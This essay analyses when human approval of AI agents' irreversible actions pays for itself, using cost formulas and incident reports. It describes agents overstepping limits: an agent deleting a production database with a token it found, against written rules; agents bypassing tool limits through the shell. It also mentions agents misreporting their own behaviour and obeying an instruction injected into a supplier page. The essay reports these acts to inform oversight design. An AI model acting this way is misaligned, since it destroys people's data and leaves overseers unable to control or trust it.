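# The economics of human review for irreversible actions by AI agents

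## What an approval gate does and which actions cannot be undone

Human review of AI agents means that an agent must get a person's permission before it takes certain actions. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can do things like delete files, send email, pay invoices and change live systems. Some of these actions cannot be undone. Review can prevent a loss only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong, and the reviewer's time costs money and delays the work. An organization therefore has to decide which actions are worth reviewing.

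### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes a well-known case from April 2026 at PocketOS, the small company he founded, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. An agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and, without being told to, tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

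The agent deleted the live production database and the backups in the same volume with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send the provider commands. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent did not ask anyone for permission, and the API had no confirmation step. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates the deletion to April 24 and reports that Crane was watching on his computer as it happened, then began to get text messages because systems were going down.

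Crane published his account about 30 hours later. At that point the newest usable backup was three months old, and he had spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On April 27 he wrote that Railway had recovered the data, which many retellings leave out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's own account, that the customer was running again with all its data. In the end, the damage was a few days of disruption and a lot of emergency work, which is bad for a small business but much less than losing three months of records.

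### How an agent acts and where a gate stops it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. Definitions vary, as the Singapore government agency IMDA acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but they usually include some ability to plan and act over several steps toward a goal the user has set.

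A language model on its own produces only text. In an agent, ordinary software around the model lists the available tools for it. The model writes a request to use one, the software runs the request and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds. The PocketOS deletion was a single request of this kind.

The request exists as text before anything happens, so the surrounding software can hold it. An approval gate stops the agent until someone approves or rejects a proposed action. Telling the agent to be careful does not guarantee that it will stop. Crane's agent ran a destructive command that the user had not asked for, despite written rules against doing so. IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

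At a typical approval gate, the agent proposes an action, such as a $4,000 payment to a new supplier. The software checks that type of action against a policy and, if the policy requires review, pauses the agent and sends a request to a reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that the request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and what the agent has done so far. The reviewer approves or rejects the action, and in some systems can edit it first. If they approve it, the software runs it and the agent carries on. If they reject it, the agent has to stop or find another way. A log records who made the decision, why and when. If nobody answers, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, while IMDA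 advises denying the action.

One approval can cover many actions. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, needs no permission to read a file. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) is permanent for that project or command. Once a user has given that permission, later commands of the same kind run without human review unless monitoring software flags one as suspicious. An organization can therefore have an approval requirement under which people review very few actions.

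A gate also checks only the actions that go through it. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, already asked people to confirm a deletion. The agent had a token for the API, so it was never asked to confirm.

The reviewer may know little beyond what is in the request. Suppose the PocketOS deletion had required approval. The agent later said it had assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. A request based on that assumption would have described the removal of a staging volume, and the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Crane would probably have refused, since he had not asked for any deletion. A reviewer used to seeing the agent clear out test storage might well have approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer present does not make the oversight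 reliable, and notes that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior. That is a good reason to show the reviewer the exact command and the system it will affect, using information from a source other than the agent.

### What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost comparable to the harm. The definition includes cost because people can rebuild a great deal with enough labor. PocketOS's customers, for example, were rebuilding their bookings by hand on the Saturday, but that did not make the bookings safely recoverable.

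Whether an action fits the definition depends on the setting. A saved file deleted from a project under version control, which keeps earlier versions, can be restored in about a minute, but deleting the only copy of that file is permanent. Version control also has dangerous commands, such as a forced push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The rules for Crane's agent listed forced pushes as an example of what to avoid.

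Until the PocketOS incident, Railway customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the incident, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, according to Abdelwahab. An agent's API request to delete a volume was therefore irreversible before the change, but the same request could be undone for 48 hours afterward.

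Whether a backup can restore deleted data depends on similar details. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data center failure. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the situations were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, an event in Railway's own infrastructure, and Railway had a snapshot for such events.

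The data deleted in the PocketOS incident turned out to be recoverable, but Crane could not have counted on that when the agent sent its request, and Railway's API documentation described the deletion as permanent. A decision about review has to be based on what the organization can rely on beforehand, such as a tested restore procedure or an undo window of known length. The recovery also came too late for the rental offices that had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of who they were.

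Other actions are hard to undo because they reach people outside the organization. The sender of a mistaken email can correct it but cannot make the recipient forget it. Once a payment has settled, meaning that the transfer is final, the payer can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse. IMDA names permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as irreversible actions that may call for approval. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails outside parties. It also warns about changes that trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Someone can quickly restore the old database record, but that does not cancel the customer's contract.

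Anthropic had its model Claude classify a sample of almost a million tool calls, the individual requests that agents make to use a tool. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The 0.8% figure is rough because Claude judged each call in isolation and often could not have known whether there was a backup or a delayed delete. As the Railway cases show, these can determine whether an action can be undone. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where version control is routine, so the irreversible share may well be higher in finance or customer service. Even if the true figure is several times larger, an organization could review every irreversible action without having to review most of an agent's work.

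### Approval before, monitoring during, audit afterwards

Approval happens before an action. A person can instead monitor the agent while it works and interrupt it, or audit the record afterwards.

People tend to move from approval toward monitoring as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

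This seems right for most coding work, because someone can correct a bad edit a few minutes later. It is much less convincing for a single irreversible request. Crane was at his screen during the nine seconds, and his presence did not change the outcome.

Auditing actions after the fact suits those that can be reversed. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human oversight was feasible. The agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Every action in that group is reversible, so a mistake found a week later can still be fixed. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems. Auditing irreversible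 actions may still expose a fault before the agent repeats it, but it cannot recover the first loss.

### The four outcomes of a review

An irreversible action can be harmless. Most payments, for example, are final and are also what the organization wanted. The reviewer has to pick out the harmful actions, and can be right or wrong about both harmful and harmless ones, which gives four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 proposed actions.

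| | Reviewer stops the action | Reviewer approves the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (20 actions) | 15: a loss avoided each time | 5: a loss each time |
| Harmless (980 actions) | 49: useful work blocked | 931: work goes ahead after a wait |

Six quantities describe this table and its costs. The harmful-action rate, p, is the share of proposed actions that would cause serious harm if they ran, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The loss, L, is the full cost of one harmful action that goes through. The catch rate, d, is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The wrongful-rejection rate, f, is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Each wrongful rejection costs W, which might be a late fee or an hour of an engineer's work. The review cost, c, is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay, for one action.

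The organization incurs c on all 1,000 actions, including the 931 where review only delayed completion. It incurs W on 49 actions and L on five. The entire benefit of review comes from the 15 harmful actions in the top left cell.

The approval log records 936 approvals and 64 rejections, without the table's breakdown of which were correct, so the five mistaken approvals look like the others until the damage appears. If a reviewer approved all 1,000 requests without reading them, the log would differ in only 64 entries, but c would be far lower and the catch rate would be zero. To judge whether the 15 avoided losses justify the expense, an organization has to multiply out the six quantities, most of which it has to estimate.

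## Calculating whether a review pays for itself

The simplest test compares the expected loss from an action, p × L, with the review cost, c. If the expected loss is larger, the review looks worth doing.

Factories used this rule long before AI agents existed. The statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis* as a way to decide whether to check incoming parts. A factory should inspect every part if the defective share is larger than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, although only 15 in 100,000 were bad and a bad one cost $30 to repair later. The break-even share was 1 in 100, so the testing wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly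 $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, twice the break-even share, so checking every transaction was the cheapest option.

Both answers depend on the inspector finding every defect. Baudin (2017) states this assumption in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, writing that the test "always produces an accurate diagnosis". That is reasonable for a circuit on a test bench, but not for a clerk checking a transaction. The expected loss in the store was $0.50 per transaction, so a clerk who noticed fewer than half of the mistakes would have cost more than they saved.

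### Adding missed errors and wrongful rejections

The simple test makes review look better than it is because it omits two kinds of reviewer mistake. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells risk-modeling software, points out both. When a reviewer approves an error, the organization bears the full cost of the error and also pays for the review. Reviewers also sometimes reject work that was fine.

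To include them, compare the average cost of an action with and without review. Without review the cost is pL. With review it is c, plus p(1 − d)L for the harmful actions that the reviewer misses and (1 − p)fW for the harmless ones that they stop. Subtracting the total with review from pL gives the value of reviewing one action:

**V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·W − c**

Setting V to zero and solving for d gives the break-even catch rate:

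**break-even d = (c + (1 − p)·f·W) ÷ (p·L)**

The share of errors a reviewer must catch for the review to pay for itself is the total cost of the review divided by the expected loss. If this is more than 100%, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives nearly the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review pays if its cost plus the loss from any remaining errors is less than the loss from accepting the software's output unchecked. If the reviewer introduces no new errors, the remaining errors are the ones they missed, and the condition becomes p·d·L > c.

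### A worked example

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's proposed actions would cause serious harm, at a cost of $20,000 each. A reviewer who earns $90 an hour spends one minute on each request, which costs $1.50. The delay costs another $0.50, so c is $2.00. The reviewer also stops 3% of the harmless actions, at a cost of $10 each.

These figures are illustrative, though the 3% has some basis in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of the individual permission requests they see. When harmful actions are this rare, nearly all rejections are of harmless actions, so the overall rejection rate is a fair estimate of f. Some of those users probably wanted the task done another way, in which case they lost little by rejecting the request.

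The expected loss is $20 per action, ten times the cost of a review, so review easily passes the simple test. Wrongful rejections add 0.999 × 3% × $10, or about $0.30, which brings the total cost of review to $2.30. Dividing that by the $20 expected loss gives a break-even catch rate of 11.5%.

Reviewers can fail to meet even that low threshold. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% late in long sessions. The table applies those rates to 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful.

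| Catch rate | Losses avoided | Total cost of review | Net result | Per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $23,000 | −$13,000 | −$1.30 |
| 11.5% | $23,000 | $23,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 13.6% | $27,200 | $23,000 | +$4,200 | +$0.42 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $23,000 | +$177,000 | +$17.70 |

At a catch rate of 5%, the organization spends about $46,000 on review for every $20,000 loss it prevents. At 13.6%, it saves slightly more than it spends, although more than eight of the ten harmful actions still go through.

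A review can pay for itself even when the reviewer is less accurate than the agent, contrary to Kovrr's conclusion that oversight adds value only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model. In the example, the agent's proposals are harmless 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 3% of harmless ones makes the right decision about 96.9% of the time. The review still pays for itself because a catch saves $20,000 and a wrongful rejection costs $10.

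Comparing a reviewer's accuracy with the software's can show whether review will increase the share of correct decisions, but not whether the review is worth its cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied software that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The paper proved that handing over a set of cases increases that share only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on those cases. In its test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. To decide which cases were worth reviewing, however, the paper used costs. It set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times that of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at three times. It assigned the same costs to the reviewer's mistakes as to the software's.

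### How the answer moves with each input

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input in turn. The dollar figures are the value of one review at a catch rate of 13.6%.

| Input | Break-even if halved | Value if halved | Break-even if doubled | Value if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p or L | 23.0% | −$0.94 | 5.7% | +$3.14 |
| c | 6.5% | +$1.42 | 21.5% | −$1.58 |
| f or W | 10.7% | +$0.57 | 13.0% | +$0.12 |

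The harmful-action rate and the loss have practically the same effect because the formula multiplies them. Halving either one, or doubling the review cost, turns a small gain into a loss. Wrongful rejections matter much less at $10 each, but they can become the largest cost. If each one wasted $100 of an engineer's time, the break-even catch rate would rise to 25%.

A large enough potential loss can justify using even a poor reviewer. If the harmful action would cost $1 million, the break-even catch rate is about 0.2%, and a reviewer who catches only 5% still saves nearly $48 per action. This supports Anthropic's advice that users keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

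In practice, the inputs change together. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. If an agent improves until only one action in 2,000 is harmful, the break-even catch rate in the table is 23%. But the reviewer now sees half as many harmful requests and may well catch a smaller share of them. An organization that updates p but not d after an improvement will overestimate the value of review.

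Individual actions can also differ widely from the average. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from one tenth of the actions, which the organization can recognize in advance, and that 1% of those are harmful. Reviewing all 1,000 actions gains $420. Reviewing only the risky 100 gains about $2,490, because the reviewer catches the same errors and the organization saves $2.30 on each of the other 900. Kovrr also recommends concentrating review where it pays, but its threshold multiplies detection rate by loss and omits the error rate. In the example, that product is $2,720 and a review costs $2.00, so the threshold would justify reviewing almost any action. The threshold has to use p·d·L, with p estimated separately for each type of action.

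Within one type of action, the formula gives the same answer every time, so the organization should review all actions of that type or none. AI reviewers seem to follow this logic when they know the numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test with 540 separate sessions of Claude Code, in which an AI reviewer could check lines in another AI's draft. A full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average when the stated error rate was above 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked everything or nothing, and the switch between the two came near 4.5%. At an error rate of 5%, where the two choices took nearly the same time on average, 54% of reviewers checked every line.

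### When unreviewed errors spread

The calculation so far assumes that the loss from one action doesn't depend on how many others go unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. A manufacturer's purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page that contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

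Their model uses a for the share of actions that run without review, and h for the expected harm from one unreviewed action if errors do not spread. A third number, β, measures how strongly they do spread. The average cost per action is:

**T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)**

The first part is the cost of reviewing. In the second part, the harm from each unreviewed action grows from h toward h(1 + β) as the organization reviews less. The slope of T is −c + h + 2βha. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest unreviewed share:

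**a\* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)**

The organization should review every action if the formula gives a number below zero, and none if it gives a number above one. When β is zero, the best policy is also to review either every action or none. When errors spread and h is somewhat below c, it can be best to review only some actions.

Darapaneni and colleagues set β at 1.5 and report that a low-stakes agent, whose expected harm is a third of the review cost, should run 78% of its actions unreviewed. The formula gives 67% for a ratio of one third and 78% for a ratio of 0.3, so they probably calculated with 0.3 and rounded it in the text. Their figure of 8% for a medium-stakes agent, with a ratio of 0.8, is correct. They also write that full autonomy does not pay when errors spread, but under their formula it does when the ratio is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 2β), which is 0.25 here. Even at a ratio of 0.3, the best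 mix of reviewed and unreviewed actions is only slightly cheaper than no review. If a review costs $1.00, the average cost per action is $0.73 with the best mix and $0.75 with no review.

The more serious problem is that the reviewer in this model catches every harmful action. If the reviewer instead catches only a share d, and a missed action spreads like an unreviewed one, then starting from no review, each of the first reviews saves h·d·(1 + 2β). For the low-stakes agent, whose expected harm is 0.3 times the review cost, that covers the cost only if the reviewer catches more than 83% of harmful actions. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected harm has to be about 1.8 times the review cost for any review to cover its cost.

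Spreading can also make a review pay for itself when it would otherwise lose money. In the running example h is $20, and if β were 1.5, the first reviews would each save $4.00 and cost $2.30, even at a catch rate of 5%. This holds only if the $20,000 excludes the later damage; otherwise the calculation counts that damage twice. The result depends heavily on β, which Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge nobody has estimated for a real deployment. Their formula shows that catching a mistake is worth more when the agent would repeat it, but an organization cannot yet use it to decide what share of actions to review.

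Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume more realistically that a review removes only a fixed fraction of the error. They consider long tasks, such as writing a literature review, in which the error grows with each step since the last review and reviews cost more as the draft gets longer. Under these assumptions, they prove that the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work goes on. But their agent can revise earlier work after each review. If an agent sends a payment between two reviews, the second reviewer can stop further payments but cannot take back the one already sent.

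Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest a ceiling on total spending, borrowed from Gordon and Loeb, who showed that, under broad assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. In the running example, the ceiling is $7.36 per action. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6% prevents only $2.72 of expected loss, so a review can cost far less than the ceiling and still lose money.

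### When the harmful-action rate is uncertain

Serious harm is rare, so an organization seldom knows p precisely. If it cares only about average cost, it can put its best estimate into the formula and ignore the uncertainty, because V is linear in p. But it should not treat a clean record as proof that p is zero. An agent that has taken 1,000 actions without harm has a recorded harm rate of zero, and at that rate no review would pay for itself.

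Baudin discusses the same problem for suppliers that have never delivered a defective part. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 1,000 harmless actions, the rule gives a harmful-action rate of 1 in 1,002, almost exactly the rate in the running example. It initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, which is probably too pessimistic for an agent that has already passed some testing.

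An organization can also estimate how high p might plausibly be. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it takes 2,995 error-free cases to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same formula, 1,000 harmless actions rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that upper limit, the break-even catch rate in the running example is 3.8%, so even the reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful actions is worth paying. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the break-even catch rate is 38%.

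These sample sizes assume that each case is independent. Invoices that share a supplier's template tend to go wrong together, so a thousand of them are weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. The record also has to describe the current agent. SPC for Excel warns that a factory can stop inspecting every part only while the supplier's process is stable, and that it must keep checking enough parts to know whether the process is still stable. Changing an agent's model or giving it new tools is like changing suppliers, so the earlier record may no longer apply.

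### Losses large enough to threaten the organization

A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $20,000 has the same expected value as a certain loss of $20. Expected value is a reasonable guide for a company that can absorb the $20,000 loss and will take many such risks, but a bad one for a company that the loss might put out of business.

Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Losing a fraction x of a firm's capital then counts as −ln(1 − x) instead of x. A loss of 10% of capital therefore counts as about 1.05 times its money value, a loss of 50% as about 1.4 times, and a loss of 90% as about 2.6 times.

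If a firm has about $22,200 of capital, the $20,000 loss in the running example would take 90% of it, and the firm should treat it as a loss of about $51,200. This lowers the break-even catch rate from 11.5% to 4.5%. A reviewer who catches 5% of harmful actions then gains the firm the equivalent of $0.26 per action instead of losing it $1.30. A firm with $20 million in capital would have no reason to adjust the figure, so a small firm may be right to review actions that a large one lets through, even with the same agent and reviewer.

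The adjustment should use the total the firm could lose from one cause. For a firm with $400,000, a single $20,000 loss is 5% of its capital and hardly changes the calculation. If the agent makes the same mistake 18 times before anyone notices, the firm has lost 90%. Logarithmic utility gives no useful answer when the firm could lose everything, because the loss of utility is then infinite and any review with any chance of catching the mistake would be worth any price. In that case, the firm should ask whether the agent needs to be able to take the action.

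### Losses borne by other people

An organization estimating L naturally counts what it would have to pay itself, but some of the harm falls on others, as it did on the rental offices after the PocketOS deletion. In the purchasing example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the rival supplier loses sales, and workers could be at risk if the supplies affect safety.

Suppose the agent's owner would pay $5,000 of the $20,000 loss and its customers would bear the rest. The owner's expected loss is then $5 per action, and the owner's break-even catch rate is 46%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% would cost the owner a net $1.62 per action, so the owner drops the review, even though it would produce a net gain of $0.42 per action when everyone's losses are counted.

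*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this gap into a model of companies that deploy agents. Each company chooses how much to spend on checking its agents' work, but bears only part of the cost when something goes wrong. The smaller its share of that cost, the less it spends on checking. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would raise this spending by making the company pay for more of the harm.

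*Operational Agency* (2026) applies a similar test from negligence law, Judge Learned Hand's formula, to AI systems. The formula finds a party negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss, and human oversight can count as a precaution. This differs from the simple test in that the loss includes what the injured person suffers. Read literally, it also has the simple test's flaw of assuming that review prevents the harm, when a reviewer might approve the harmful action anyway.

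More spending on verification does not always benefit society, though. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert computing capacity from their assigned work, which raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms. Each firm takes that risk as given and ignores its own contribution to it. Yet when every firm spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. Pinter finds that society can gain if firms together shift some spending from AI capacity to verification, but that extra verification alone does not necessarily help. This is a theoretical result about whole economies, and it gives a single company little reason to leave its customers' losses out of L.

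Wrongful rejections can also harm outsiders. If a reviewer blocks a legitimate refund, the organization may lose a few minutes while the customer goes without the money for a week. An estimate that includes customers' losses in L should also include their losses in W, which can make review less attractive.

Sometimes the law requires a review. Darapaneni and colleagues hold that decisions with legal effects on a person, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers, must have human review whatever the cost. An organization can still use the formula in these cases. Kovrr notes that the organization then has to find how to make the compulsory review effective at the lowest cost. To do that, it needs to know its catch rate.

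## Estimating the loss from an unreviewed action

The break-even formula needs a harmful-action rate, p, and a loss, L, for each type of action. An organization can list every action the agent can take, group the actions by what would happen if one went wrong, and estimate p and L for each group.

### Listing what the agent can do

The list should start from the agent's credentials (its passwords, access tokens and accounts) rather than its job description. A list of the tasks Crane gave his agent at PocketOS would not have included deleting storage. Someone has to look up every operation that each credential permits.

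If the agent can use the shell, the list must also cover whatever a program on that machine could do, because rules on the agent's other tools do not apply to shell commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this gap in 77 of 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files. An agent that could not delete a file with its built-in tool could run the shell's delete command instead. Of the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a working attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

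The next step is to group the actions by consequence. An email to a colleague and an email to 5,000 customers go through the same tool but belong in different groups. The table gives invented estimates for an agent that pays invoices.

| Group | Actions per month | p | L | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing one customer | 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 |
| Paying an established supplier | 3,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $2,000 | $1 |
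| Changing a supplier's bank details | 40 | 1 in 200 | $30,000 | $150 |
| Deleting accounting records | 1 | 1 in 4 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

In the running example, a review costs $2.30, including the cost of wrongful rejections. At that price, the emails and routine payments are not worth reviewing even if the reviewer is perfect. The other two groups contain 41 actions a month but account for $11,000 of the $15,000 in expected monthly losses. Reviewing all 41 would cost about $94.

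Deleting records has a high p because paying invoices never requires it. If the agent proposes a deletion, there is a good chance that something has gone wrong. Actions outside an agent's job are often the best ones to review because they are rare and a large share of them are harmful.

### Adding up the cost of one harmful action

The loss, L, is easier to estimate in parts. Suppose an agent deletes a company's live order database, and the company restores it from the previous night's backup. The figures for this case are also invented, and they add up to the $20,000 in the running example.

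| Part of the loss | Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery work | 40 hours at $90 | $3,600 |
| Lost data | 50 hours at $30 to re-enter a day's orders | $1,500 |
| Downtime | 6 hours at $1,500 of lost profit | $9,000 |
| Customer compensation | 60 customers at $50 | $3,000 |
| Legal and reputational cost | $1,400 of legal advice and one lost customer worth $1,500 | $2,900 |

Downtime is the largest item here, as it commonly is in cyber insurance claims, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). This loss is easy to overstate, so the company should count lost profit rather than lost revenue and leave out orders that customers place the next day instead.

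Insurance policies are useful for checking whether a loss estimate leaves anything out. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small US businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists easily forgotten costs that the policy may cover, such as preserving evidence, notifying people who received wrong information, and paying for the computing an agent uses while stuck in a loop. The policy may also cover regulatory proceedings and some fines.

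The $20,000 estimate assumes the backup works. If the restore has a 10% chance of failing, and rebuilding the data would bring the loss to $200,000, L is 0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $200,000, or $38,000. A company that has never tested its backup should probably assume a failure rate well above zero.

Among published reports of agents' mistakes where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, 31% of cases were easy to fix, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. These shares probably overstate how serious agents' mistakes usually are, because a person who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it.

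### How much the loss can vary

A widely reported case from October 2026 shows how expensive a failed backup can be, although an AI agent may not have been involved. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before the premiere. Sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* blamed an agent with access to the production server, an allegation repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4 denied this, and its investigation found human error and no AI involvement, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026).

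The raw footage survived, so the season could be re-edited, but the launch moved to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet* as reporting that hundreds of days of work were lost. At an assumed $500 a day, 200 days would cost $100,000, excluding the cost of the delay. The case can't be used to estimate p for AI agents, but it can help estimate L, because the same deletion by an agent would have cost as much.

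In September 2026 a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the claim to a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it remains an allegation. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analyzes stock-options data. It treated Windows links to other locations, called junctions, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The damage also made the project's version history unrecoverable, and Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup. With a recent copy on another machine, the developer might have lost only an hour.

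The amount of data deleted is a poor guide to the loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another deletion in 2026. Much of a home directory that size may be software and media the owner can download again, while a few megabytes of customer records may be irreplaceable. An organization can estimate the loss better by asking how long it would take to rebuild what the agent can reach, and whether that is possible at all.

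### Pricing one approval as a whole

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the alleged loss of 48,218 files to a single cleanup script written by an AI agent. A user who approves such a script approves all its deletions in one decision.

The deletions in a script are not independent, because if the script follows the wrong link, every deletion after that is wrong too. Suppose a firm prices each deletion separately, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm and a cost of $5 to replace a file. The expected loss is half a cent per deletion, which seems too small to justify review. For the whole script, the same chance of harm applies to a loss of about $241,000, so the expected loss is $241 per approval. A $2.30 review would break even if it caught about 1% of harmful scripts. A script takes longer to read than a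 simple command, but even a $20 review would need to catch only about 8% to break even.

The real loss could also be larger than the sum of the losses from deleting each file alone, because a script that deletes everything may also delete the spare copies.

For a lasting permission, such as the one CodeBuddy users can give for shell commands, the loss, L, has to include the harm that later uses of the command could do. For a batch of 300 payments approved together, L should reflect the chance that one mistake, such as the agent reading the wrong column of a spreadsheet, affects all 300.

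### Estimating the harmful-action rate

Collections of incidents cannot provide p. Zhong and colleagues gathered their 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it did damage.

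Calculating p from this collection would require dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of all actions those agents proposed, but nobody has counted the harmless ones. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but this may only be because Claude Code has more users or because its users report more problems on GitHub. People are also more likely to publish large losses than small ones, so the average loss in these reports would overstate L.

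The study is more informative about causes. Problems with the harness, the software that runs the agent's tool calls, contributed to 218 reports, model mistakes to 168, and problems with user review to 105. Many reports had more than one cause. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The study is therefore mostly evidence about what happens when nobody reviews an action, and weak evidence about how often an attentive reviewer would miss a harmful one.

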